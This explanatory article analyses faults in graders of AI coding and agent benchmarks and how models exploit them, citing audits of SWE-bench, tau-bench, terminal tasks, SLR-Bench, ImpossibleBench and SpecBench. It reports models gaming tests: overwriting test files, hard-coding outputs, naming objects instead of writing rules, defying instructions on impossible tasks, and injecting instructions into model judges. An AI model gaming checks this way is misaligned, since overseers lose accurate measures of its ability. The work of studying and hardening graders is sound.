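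The audit chose tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It represents 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. The true share could be higher, since the other 362 tasks may also have tests that reject some correct patches. But o3 solved those tasks consistently, so their tests accept at least one kind of solution.

In the same article, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a successor with 731 public tasks that require larger code changes. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, after an audit described in its article *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task. The agents' review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) and the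 engineers' review found 249 (34.1%), so OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

"Broken" here includes tasks whose tests accept incorrect code as well as tasks whose tests reject correct code. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, weak tests were the engineers' most common choice of main problem. Those tasks make up more than a quarter of the ones they called broken. The corresponding figure from the agents' review was 4.1% of the benchmark. The 30% figure therefore overstates the share of tasks that reject correct code.

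OpenAI conducted both audits, and its models are among those the benchmarks score, so it has an interest in finding that the benchmarks caused their failures. The pylint and SymPy examples are convincing and easy to check, but they don't establish how common such faults are. Other people have reached broadly similar conclusions. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports one person's audit of the whole set, which classed 15% to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable.

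*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a method that relies less on judgement, used to audit 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection for training coding agents. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol looked for details in the tests that a correct patch might reasonably handle differently. For each detail, a coding agent wrote a patch that followed the task description but differed there, and the researchers ran the tests on it. In 1,091 tasks (48%), the tests rejected a patch that one of the models considered a reasonable reading of the description. Both models upheld that verdict for 963 tasks (43% of all those audited).

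This is the reverse of Rajan's attack, since the agents write correct patches designed to fail the tests instead of wrong patches designed to pass them. It has a similar limit, because the agents deliberately departed from the reference patch on details that the tests might check too strictly, whereas an ordinary agent might follow the repository's conventions and write what the tests expect. The 48% is the share of tasks whose tests reject at least one reasonable patch, so the share of correct patches that fail could be much smaller.

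### Both faults in one benchmark

Both faults arise because maintainers write tests for a fix they already know. They know what its functions are called, so their tests call those functions by name. They also know how the fix works, so they may see no need to test cases that it obviously handles. A single test can have both faults if it requires an unstated function name and calls that function on only one input.

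The benchmark's maintainers counted both kinds of fault while repairing it (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*). They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89. The table sorts these 480 tasks by main defect.

| Main defect | Tasks | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading software or environment | 247 | Rejects correct patches |
| Tests require something the instructions leave out | 141 | Rejects correct patches |
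| Tests leave part of the change unchecked | 34 | Accepts wrong patches |
| Instructions give away part of the tests or solution | 22 | Makes the task too easy |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 15 | Rejects correct patches |
| Other | 21 | Varies |

For 223 of the tasks in the first row, the only specific change was to files such as the scripts that run the tests, and many of those changes may never have altered a verdict. The 66% figure therefore doesn't show that 66% of the benchmark was broken.

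The combined effect of the two faults on a score depends on how good the model is. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. In 10, the tests reject every correct patch because they require a name that nobody could guess. In another 20, the tests accept half of all wrong patches. The other 70 have perfect tests. Assume that a model is equally likely to solve each kind of task.

| Tasks truly solved | Points added by weak tests | Points lost to narrow tests | Score | Share of failures that are really correct patches |
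|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 2 | 26 | 3% |
| 50 | 5 | 5 | 50 | 10% |
| 95 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 86 | 68% |

These scores follow the pass-rate formula with both error rates at 10%. As models improve, they produce fewer wrong patches for weak tests to accept and more correct patches for narrow tests to reject, so the benchmark goes from overstating their ability to understating it.

As with answer checkers, mistakes make up a larger share of the rejections when the model is strong, which helps explain OpenAI's 59.4%.

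In this example, no model can honestly score above 90, but a model could exceed that limit by remembering the hidden names from its training data. Something like this has happened on SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the task didn't mention, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning roughly which release of the Django web framework had introduced it. Near the limit, a model can therefore score higher because it remembers more, even if it is no better at programming.

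Repairing the tasks whose tests were too narrow removes that limit. Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of the 642 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2 (99.4%), and the weakest of the eleven systems tested scored 87.2%. Dan and colleagues usually fixed a task by adding to its instructions whatever the tests required but the instructions left out. They wrote almost no new tests and instead removed 33 tasks whose tests were too weak. Some weak tests evidently remain. When Rajan used Sonnet 5.5 to attack 100 of the repaired tasks, a wrong patch passed the tests on 23 of them.

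Dan and colleagues conclude that the strongest systems fail fewer than 1% of the tasks, which is true of recorded failures. But if 1% of Opus 5's passes were wrong, it would have about six undetected failures besides the four recorded ones. Claude Fable 5.1, in second place, is only two tasks behind, so a few wrong passes could easily reverse their order.

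## Graders of agent tasks

The usual grader for an agent that rebooks a flight or repairs a server is a state check, which inspects the database or machine after the agent finishes. It can't distinguish between two agents that produce the same final state for very different reasons.

### When the right outcome is no change

In tau-bench, an agent handles requests from customers of an airline or a shop and edits the company's database. Some requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, break the company's rules, and the agent should refuse them. For those tasks, the correct final database is the same as the original.

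Suppose four agents receive such a request. The first looks up the ticket, finds the rule and refuses. The second promises the change but never makes it, the third crashes before its first action, and the fourth changes the ticket. The state check correctly fails the fourth agent, but it passes the other three, even though only the first handled the request correctly.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* using an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. Exactly 38% of the airline tasks are impossible by design, compared with 6% of the retail tasks, so the empty agent evidently passed all the impossible airline tasks and no others. The GPT-4o agent must have failed some of the impossible tasks, presumably by making changes that the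 rules forbid.

Zhu and colleagues call this an overestimate of 38%, which is right for an agent that does nothing. For a working agent, the overestimate is the share of tasks it passes by leaving the database unchanged for the wrong reason. For example, out of 100 tasks, an agent might correctly make 40 of the 62 required changes, correctly refuse 20 of the 38 impossible requests, and give up in confusion on another 9 impossible requests. It would score 69, although it handled only 60 tasks properly.

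Another 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks require the agent to give information from the database. The grader only checks whether the reply contains the right text, so an agent that recites the whole database passes. Zhu and colleagues list this as a separate overestimate of 40%, but that figure probably includes the 38 points the empty agent already gets.

To close the larger gap, a grader has to check for something that an idle agent can't produce, such as a record of looking up the ticket or a reply with the right reason for refusing. Both checks can cause new errors. Requiring a lookup may fail an agent that learned the ticket type from the customer, and grading the reply requires a text match or a model judge. People who can't modify the grader can still report a separate score for tasks that require the agent to change something, since an idle agent gets zero on those.

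### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu and colleagues based the Agentic Benchmark Checklist on their study of 17 widely used agent benchmarks and earlier reports of faults in them. The checklist is based on two conditions. A benchmark has task validity if an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. It has outcome validity if the grader gives a positive result if and only if the agent solved the task.

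False-positive and false-negative rates measure only outcome validity. If an agent can read the folder that holds the reference solution, it can submit a correct solution without having the ability being tested. The grader is right to accept that solution, but the score is misleading because the task no longer measures the ability. This is a failure of task validity, which can be hard to separate from a failure of outcome validity. Zhu and colleagues present the empty agent as a failure of task validity, but their detailed findings list it under the checks for outcome validity. The second label seems more accurate, since the grader passes an agent that did no work.

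The checklist has three requirements for state checks. The reference should include every final state that a successful agent could reach. The check should also cover records that should not change, so that it detects when an agent cancels the wrong booking along with the right one. Finally, the expected state should be complex enough that a trivial action is unlikely to produce it. The impossible requests in tau-bench do not meet this last requirement.

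Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven, with outcome validity in seven, and gaps in reporting in all ten. The table lists the main faults they themselves measured.

| Benchmark | Fault | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| tau-bench | An unchanged database counts as a correct refusal | 38 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents can overwrite the test files | 100% without solving a task |
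| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | Random tests vary the numbers but not the array shapes or memory layouts | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena (use of websites) | Text matching ignores extra content, and a model judge accepts some empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld (use of a desktop computer) | Websites changed after release, so checks look for page elements that have gone | 28 points too low on browser tasks |

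These effects aren't comparable. The tau-bench and SWE-Lancer figures measure what an agent could gain without doing any work, whereas the KernelBench figure comes from re-examining programs that an AI system had written in earlier research. The OSWorld figure may be an upper limit. The website changes broke 13 of the 46 browser tasks (28%), so an agent would lose 28 percentage points only if it could have solved all 13. OSWorld also shows that a grader that depends on live websites can become wrong without anybody editing it.

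Zhu and colleagues then used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known vulnerabilities in web applications. One check counted an attack as successful if a delay command appeared in the database log, although a command can be logged without running. This error raised scores by 32.5 points. Another check was meant to detect whether the attacked application had contacted a forbidden server, but the agents could contact that server directly. The researchers suspected a bug because agents passed this check in every trial run, and fixing it lowered success rates by 10%. They reported a total reduction of 33 points, only slightly more than the effect of the first error, perhaps because many attempts had benefited from both.

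### Faults shared by a whole benchmark

A single fault in the software that runs a benchmark can affect every task in it. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an April 2026 audit in which UC Berkeley researchers built an agent to exploit such faults. The agent scored 100% or almost 100% on six benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld, without solving any tasks.

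In May, the same team published an audit of ten benchmarks, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). They used BenchJack, a tool in which a coding agent reads a benchmark's source code and maps the points where the grader handles data that the tested agent controls. The coding agent then searches for known types of fault and builds an exploit to demonstrate them. BenchJack found 219 faults and produced a working exploit for every benchmark. The exploits earned near-perfect scores on nine of the ten.

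Wang and colleagues sort the faults into eight classes. Some faults that Zhu and colleagues found in their audit fit the same classes, so the table also uses them as examples.

| Class of fault | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent works in the same environment as the grader and can alter it | SWE-Lancer's test files |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution | Reference answers exposed in WebArena |
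| Code execution in the grader | The grader runs or parses the agent's data as code | Harmful code sent to a test server |
| Prompt injection | The agent's output contains instructions to a model judge | A reply that asks for a high score |
| Weak string matching | The right keywords are enough to pass | Reciting tau-bench's database |
| Gaps in the grading logic | The grader checks something easier than the task | tau-bench's unchanged database |
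| Trusting untrusted output | The grader relies on a report that the agent can change | Test results in SWE-bench |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has access that it doesn't need | Unrestricted internet access |

The fault in SWE-bench can let an incorrect patch pass even if the tests are perfect. The benchmark runs the tests in a container with the agent's patch, then reads the results reported from that container. It restores the official test files before the run, but not other files the patch may have added, and one of those can change the reported results.

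Some faults do no harm on their own. Internet access, for example, helps an agent cheat only if there is something useful to find online. The working exploits are therefore better evidence about the benchmarks than the count of 219 faults.

A near-perfect score for an exploit doesn't mean the benchmark's published scores are false. BenchJack could read the grader's code while building the exploit, which an agent under test usually can't do. But Wang and colleagues required the exploit to run through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model, so a model that discovered the same fault could exploit it. Something similar has already affected IQuest-Coder-V1's claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the project's commit history.

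### Terminal tasks that models passed without solving

Other faults each affect only one task. They are common in terminal benchmarks, where an agent works at a command line and each task comes with its own tests. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five such benchmarks. It gave each task to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and told the models to find a way to pass without solving it. The models couldn't see the grader's source code.

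In one task, the agent has to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Models passed without a working display by installing empty packages with the right names, starting a dummy process, or replacing the program that reports the resolutions. Fixing the grader to block one of these exploits would leave the other two in place. In another task, the agent has to write a script that copies a disk image. A model instead created a second name for the same file, which passed because the grader checked only that the file existed and had the right contents. The grader also needed to check that the copy was independent, for example by changing one file and seeing whether the other changed too.

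A model told to cheat in such an audit may still solve the task properly, so a pass isn't necessarily an exploit. How often this happens depends heavily on the model. In *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on the same data, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task legitimately in 1,027 of 2,462 attempts, compared with 38 of 2,163 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers therefore used a model to review all 4,848 passing attempts, and it classified 3,632 (75%) as exploits.

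Zhong and colleagues manually checked the first 49 tasks with at least one supposed exploit and found no mistakes. If those 49 are typical, the formula for clean results puts the share of wrongly listed tasks below about 6%. The check didn't cover attempts that the judge had called legitimate, so the audit may have missed some exploitable tasks.

Three papers with overlapping authors report the results, and their totals differ. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest and highest count.

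| Paper | Exploitable tasks | Tasks audited | Share | Exploitable in Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bercovich and colleagues, April 2026 | 331 | 1,860 | 17.8% | 14 of 89 |
| Zhong and colleagues, June 2026 | 323 | 1,968 | 16.4% | 13 of 89 |
| Zeng and colleagues, October 2026 | 409 | 1,860 | 22.0% | 47 of 89 |

The numbers of audited tasks differ because the five benchmarks share 108 tasks, which the total of 1,968 counts twice. Zhong and colleagues removed duplicates from the exploitable tasks but not from the total, so the proportion of exploitable tasks should be 323 of 1,860, or 17.4%.

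The rise from 323 to 409 is harder to explain. Both papers count 238 exploitable tasks in SETA, the largest of the five collections, so the whole increase comes from the other four, where the count rose from 85 to 171. Both papers report 3,632 exploits, but in the dataset that Bercovich and colleagues released, these belong to only 331 tasks, so they can't support a count of 409. An initial screening of more than 40,000 attempts can't support it by itself either, because it produced only 395 candidate tasks. The higher count must therefore rely on other evidence or contain a mistake.

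A later experiment by Zeng and colleagues makes the higher count more plausible. They gave newer models three attempts each to exploit 102 Terminal-Bench tasks in their original form. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 87% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 69%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also in the audit, succeeded on 37%, a much larger share than 13 of 89 (15%). However, they chose these tasks for an experiment on repairing graders, and the tasks may be more exploitable than average. The SETA tasks in the same experiment came from the list of those already known to be exploitable.

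The 323 tasks are best treated as a documented minimum for early-2026 models. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, neither 15% nor 53% is a good estimate of what current models could exploit. Neither figure shows how often models exploit a grader when nobody tells them to.

### Testing a grader before use

The easiest test of an agent grader is to submit no work. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports this test for every task in ReviveBench, a benchmark in which agents revive old scientific software or rebuild engineering programs from a specification. The untouched workspace failed every task, as it should. The same test would have quickly exposed tau-bench's problem.

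A grader that fails an agent for doing nothing can still pass one that does only a little work. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, therefore use a harder test of their graders. In each of their 3,000 tasks, an agent sees examples of what a scientific program does and has to write a new program that behaves the same way on hidden inputs. Before releasing a task, the researchers submit three fake programs, each of which returns an output from the published examples instead of calculating one. They release the task only if all three fail and the original scientific program passes.

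These tests use only a few submissions for each task. A designer who has a reference solution can make many more by altering it, which is the metamorphic method Xin used on answer checkers. *GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to a benchmark of simulated smartphone tasks. Each task has a reference sequence of actions that change something, such as sending a message or moving an appointment. The grader matches the agent's actions to this sequence, ignores actions that only read information, and allows independent actions in any order. A copy of the reference with two independent actions swapped should therefore pass, while a copy that sends a message to the wrong person should fail.

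Gaia2's grader requires exact matches for items such as contact IDs, uses a model judge for flexible text, and checks timing. Froger and colleagues compared this grader with a model judge alone, using 450 attempts that people had labelled.

| Grader | Agreement with people | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge alone | 72% | 53% | 83% |
| Gaia2's grader | 98% | 99% | 95% |

These figures imply that roughly 30% of the attempts were correct. If so, the model judge alone accepted about a third of the incorrect attempts, while Gaia2's grader accepted fewer than 1%, or one or two attempts. Using exact rules wherever possible clearly helped. But a model in training still learned to exploit the judge inside Gaia2's grader. The grader includes checks against such attempts, and testing those checks requires submissions written to deceive the judge.

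Numerical tasks need a test for the opposite error. A specification may prescribe a method that cannot reach the accuracy the grader requires. For example, if the method has an error of 1% at the prescribed settings and the grader allows only 0.1%, every faithful solution fails. Liu and colleagues recommend an achievability probe, in which the designer checks whether the prescribed method can meet the grader's threshold. A reference solution may not reveal this problem if it uses a more accurate method than the specified one.

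Liu and colleagues found 28 defects in their graders while building and auditing ReviveBench's 23 tasks. Of these, 24 made the graders reject correct work and two made them accept incorrect work. They had at first blamed the model for all but one of the 28. These are counts of defects, so they don't show what share of correct submissions the graders rejected. The imbalance may also reflect how people find defects. When a strong model fails an apparently easy task, somebody usually investigates, but a wrong pass attracts little attention.

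They also recommend looking for agreement among independent submissions. If several models write different programs that give the same answer, and the reference gives a different one, the reference should be rechecked. Agreement helps a designer decide which failures to investigate first, but it doesn't prove the reference wrong, since the models may share a misunderstanding.

One of the defects was that a grader relied on a diagnostic value reported by the submitted program. The task was to simulate fluid flow, and the grader used this value to check the physics. A 134-line program skipped the simulation, evaluated formulas printed in the specification, and set the diagnostic to zero. After the researchers renamed one field in its output, the program passed in full. The grader should have calculated the diagnostic from the submitted flow. Two models met the pass criteria on all 13 rebuilding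 tasks, but Liu and colleagues warn that the result on this one doesn't show that either model can write a fluid simulator.

After these repairs, the designer still needs to measure the error rate on cases that were not used to make them. Li and colleagues froze their grader before auditing it, because a grader will do well on cases that its designers used to correct it. In a blinded audit of 200 cases, it had 2% false acceptances and 2% false rejections. Each rate reflects only a handful of errors, so the true rates could easily be twice as high.

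### How to score an attempt that cheats

If some attempts pass by exploiting the grader, the score depends on how evaluators count them. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 40 solve the task, 30 exploit the grader and 30 fail. The score is 40% if the exploits count as failures, 57% (40 of 70) if they are left out, and 70% if they count as successes.

Counting exploits as failures assumes that the model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, which may be too harsh if it exploited the grader only because that was easier. Leaving those tasks out assumes that the model would have solved them as often as the rest, which may be too generous if it cheats mainly on tasks it finds difficult. Counting exploits as successes measures how often the model can satisfy the grader.

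The choice can have a much larger effect on a model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating.

The estimates differ so much because success rates can fall slowly as tasks get longer. If a model's success rate drops by 5 percentage points each time task length doubles, a scoring rule that adds 20 points at every length adds four doublings to the length at which the model succeeds half the time. This makes the time horizon 16 times as long. Readers therefore need to know how exploits were counted to interpret a reported time horizon.

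The stricter rules also depend on finding the exploits. Bercovich and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 as a detector, at a threshold where it wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate attempts. It caught 82% of the exploits when it was given the agent's reasoning, but 44% when it was given only the agent's actions and their results. Without the reasoning, more than half of the exploits would still count as successes under any of the three rules.

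## Isomorphic variants that expose shortcuts

For some tasks, a tester can catch one kind of exploit by grading the model's answer again on a copy of the task in which only the names have changed. The tester doesn't need to see the model's reasoning or actions.

Researchers also use altered tasks to test models rather than verifiers. *IsoSci* (2026) pairs problems from two sciences that need the same reasoning but different knowledge. *ALBI* (2026) renames the relations in a logic puzzle and has a system solve it again. In both cases the system has to produce a new answer. If it succeeds on only one version, the cause could be a gap in its knowledge, or chance, because models don't always repeat their answers. When a tester regrades a fixed answer with a deterministic program, the verdict can't change by chance. If it does change, the first check accepted an answer that works only with the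 original names.

### One puzzle and two checks

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, call this method Isomorphic Perturbation Testing. They tried it on puzzles that give facts about several trains and state whether each is eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a rule in Prolog, a logic programming language, that separates the two groups.

In the simplest example, train0 is eastbound and has a red car called car0, while train1 is westbound and has a blue car called car1. A genuine rule is that a train is eastbound if it has a red car:

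eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,red).

T and C stand for any train and any car. A shortcut skips the rule and states the label:

eastbound(train0).

The ordinary check runs the submission together with the facts. The label "eastbound" must follow for every eastbound train (completeness) and for no westbound train (consistency). Helff and colleagues call this check extensional because it considers only which trains receive the label. Their isomorphic check runs the same test on a copy of the puzzle that renames train0 to t1, car0 to c1, and so on, but keeps the names of colours and other attributes.

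| Submission | Original puzzle | Renamed puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| A train with a red car is eastbound | Passes | Passes, because t1 has a red car |
| train0 is eastbound | Passes | Fails, because nothing makes t1 eastbound |

Let Φ be a one-to-one renaming of the objects in a task. A submission is a shortcut if it is complete and consistent on the original task but not on the renamed one.

A rule that neither mentions an object by name nor inspects how names are spelled gets the same verdict both times, because swapping the names throughout a proof about train0 turns it into a proof about t1. Every submission that the test flags therefore depends on names, though it need not be just a list of them. A rule that correctly covers nine trains and names the tenth fails just as a list of ten labels does.

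Some lists are harder to recognise. On one puzzle, GPT-5 wrote a rule saying that a train is eastbound if it contains car0_1 or one of several other named cars. Each car belongs to only one train, so the rule lists trains indirectly. The isomorphic check catches this because it renames the cars as well as the trains; renaming only the trains would not have exposed it.

### Which models submitted shortcuts

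The puzzles come from SLR-Bench, an automatically generated set with 20 levels of difficulty (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025, *SLR*). In the 2026 experiment, each model answered each of 1,000 puzzles once. The GPT-4 and Ministral models submitted no shortcuts. The table shows some of the other results. Its last column is the total of shortcuts and genuine rules, which is the score a model would get from the ordinary check alone.

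| Model | Genuine rules | Shortcuts | Score under the ordinary check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.8% | 4 | 82.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 79.5% | 83 | 87.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 67.8% | 32 | 71.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 54.8% | 0 | 54.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 47.0% | 368 | 83.8% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 45.0% | 0 | 45.0% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 38.5% | 13 | 39.8% |

With only the ordinary check, GPT-5 Nano would rank above GPT-5, even though GPT-5 found genuine rules for about 350 more puzzles. The benchmark's published scores probably never contained this error. *SLR* reports a score of only 2% for GPT-5 Nano on the hardest five levels. *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT)*, a demonstration page from the same research group, AIML-TUDA, says that the dataset includes both checks.

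Across all the models, Helff and colleagues counted 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones, and they conclude that difficulty drives models towards shortcuts. Some of the increase arises because models solve more of the easy puzzles, and a model that finds the genuine rule has no use for a shortcut. GPT-5 Nano, which supplied nearly three quarters of the total, submitted 37 shortcuts in levels 6 to 10 and 184 in levels 16 to 20, a fivefold rise. As a share of the puzzles for which it found no genuine rule, its shortcuts rose only from about 57% to 76%. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trend in text games with deliberately planted shortcuts, which most models used more often as the games got harder.

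The effect of effort is stronger than the raw counts suggest. GPT-5 Mini submitted 0, 32 and 84 shortcuts at low, medium and high effort (the detailed results for high effort add up to 83). Yet more effort also let it solve more puzzles properly, which left fewer chances for shortcuts. These are its results on the 500 puzzles in the ten harder levels:

| Effort | Puzzles without a genuine rule | Shortcuts | Share |
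|---|---|---|---|
| Low | about 415 | 0 | 0% |
| Medium | about 318 | 32 | 10% |
| High | about 205 | 82 | 40% |

This pattern doesn't hold for every model. AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, which covers many more models, lists 70, 368 and 325 shortcuts for GPT-5 Nano at the three levels of effort. It lists 4, 57 and 11 for the open model GPT-OSS 120B.

### Is reinforcement learning the cause?

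Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to RLVR because only the RLVR-trained models in their comparison submitted them. This is weak evidence, since the model families also differ in size, data and much else, and the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models.

The larger leaderboard makes the explanation look incomplete. Several reasoning models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-4.7 and GPT-5.4 Mini, have no shortcuts. Gemini 3 Flash has none either, although it found genuine rules for 80.8% of the puzzles, almost as many as GPT-5. OpenAI's models, including the open GPT-OSS series, account for about 97% of all the shortcuts on the leaderboard. Something about how OpenAI trained some of its models may therefore matter more than RLVR in general.

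A controlled training experiment gives much better evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model that had not yet gone through RLVR on the train puzzles for about 500 steps. One copy received its reward from the ordinary check and the other from the isomorphic check. The two runs were otherwise the same, with a maximum reward of 10.

In the run with the ordinary check, the rewards from the two checks stayed close until about step 250. After that, the ordinary reward kept rising while the isomorphic reward levelled off, and the gap was about 3.5 points by the end. In the run with the isomorphic check, the gap stayed near zero.

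Because the runs differed only in the grader, the ordinary check probably caused the shortcuts. Each grader seems to have had one run, so a repeat could produce a different gap or turning point. The released Olmo 3 7B, an all-purpose version of the same model, also had RLVR training (presumably on other tasks) but submitted no shortcuts. RLVR apparently taught this shortcut only when a grader rewarded it.

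The near-zero gap in the other run doesn't rule out shortcuts, because the isomorphic check both supplied the reward and measured the result. If the check can't detect a shortcut, the reward wouldn't penalize it and the gap wouldn't include it.

### Rules that overfit without using names

One shortcut of this kind identifies each train by its attributes instead of its name, which can be just as precise if the description includes enough attributes. Suppose one eastbound train has a long red car with full walls, the other has a short red car with a railing, and the two westbound trains have the same cars in blue. The simplest rule is that a train with a red car is eastbound. A model could instead describe each eastbound car in full and join the descriptions with "or". That rule contains no names, so it passes both checks, but it wrongly excludes a train whose only car is long and red and has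 a railing.

Testing on new trains would expose the problem. *INDUCTION* (2026), which presents a benchmark where models write logical definitions to fit a set of examples, concludes that fitting the examples isn't enough and recommends held-out tests. SLR-Bench could easily add such tests, since its generator has the hidden rule and can label as many new trains as a tester wants.

But new trains can cause false negatives. If the red car in the two-train puzzle were long and the blue one short, "has a long car" would explain the examples as well as "has a red car". A test on new trains would reject one of these rules, even though the puzzle gives no reason to prefer the other. Renaming avoids this because it adds no information about which rule the author had in mind.

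Renaming also works only when the names don't affect the correct answer. A tester could consistently replace every customer number when testing a program that processes customer records, but replacing 7 with 8 in a test of a function that recognises prime numbers changes the correct answer. Helff and colleagues tried the method only on train puzzles and leave open whether models take similar shortcuts in mathematics or causal reasoning.

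### Does a list of labels break the instructions?

The answer depends on how the model writes the list. According to the prompt published with SLR-Bench, a train's direction depends on its composition. The model must write a single rule of the form "eastbound(Train) :- Body." that uses only the given relations and separates the two groups perfectly, and it should aim for the shortest correct rule.

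A plain list of labels breaks these instructions because it isn't a rule of the required form and ignores what the trains are made of. The grader could have rejected it by checking its form.

GPT-5's list of cars is a harder case because it violates the purpose of the task more than its wording. The list has the required form, uses only the given relation between trains and cars, and separates the groups perfectly. The prompt contains no ban on naming cars. The list is longer than a genuine rule, but the instruction is only to aim for the shortest one, and a model that has failed to find a general rule may have nothing shorter to offer.

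Helff and colleagues suggest that training pressure may have encouraged the model to conceal the shortcut, but a simpler explanation is that the model was following the required format. The paper doesn't report how many shortcuts were plain lists and how many were disguised, so it's unclear how many a better-worded prompt might have prevented.

### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids some of this ambiguity by making honest success impossible. It changes a coding task's tests so that the tests contradict the task's description. If the task is to recognise prime numbers, for example, a changed test might require the function to reject 7. The instructions tell the model to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is wrong. A pass should mean that the model ignored these instructions.

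This design measures the model's behaviour, because the researchers deliberately made the grader wrong. They made two versions of each of 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithmic problems. The "one-off" version changes one expected result, while the "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds a copy that expects a different result. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, 54% of the conflicting ones, and 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks.

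The researchers ran the changed tests on the original SWE-bench fix and on an empty patch, and discarded any test that either one passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They could not do this check for LiveCodeBench because they had no standard solutions for it.

A test that rejects the original fix doesn't necessarily contradict the description. OpenAI's audit found that many SWE-bench tests require details the description doesn't specify, such as a function's name. If the changed test requires a different but equally acceptable detail, a model can read the test and comply without breaking any instruction. Passing the conflicting version is safer evidence of cheating, since its tests contradict each other whatever the description says. This may partly explain why GPT-5 passed fewer of those tasks, although they are also harder to cheat on.

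The rates depend heavily on the setting. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, replacing the strict prompt with a looser one raised GPT-5's pass rate from 1% to 92%. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, a looser prompt raised it only from 54% to 66%. When GPT-5 could stop and flag the task for a person, its SWE-bench rate fell to 9%. The same option lowered o3's rate from 49% to 12% but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought the rates close to zero but also lowered scores on the unmodified tasks.

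Unlike in the train puzzles, models cheated more on impossible tasks whose original versions were easier. The two results are compatible because models can solve the easy train puzzles honestly instead of taking shortcuts, but an impossible task has no honest solution at any level. A model may also need to understand the code before it can get around the tests.

Passes on impossible tasks also show how much cheating a transcript reader would miss. On the SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 recognised 42% to 65% of the passing transcripts as cheating. In one transcript that Opus 4 missed, the agent justified the wrong behaviour as backward compatibility.

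### Visible tests and held-out tests

Developers who need a working program can't make its task impossible, but they can keep some tests back. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, do this for 30 large programming tasks, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent can see and run tests that each cover one feature. The held-out tests combine those features and, according to the researchers, require nothing that the specification doesn't. They define the reward hacking gap as the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate:

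Δ = s_val − s_test

In the most extreme example, an agent tasked with writing a C compiler produced a program that recognised the visible test inputs and returned stored outputs, without compiling anything. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, so Δ was 97 points. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search software discarded that version because it ranked versions by their visible score.

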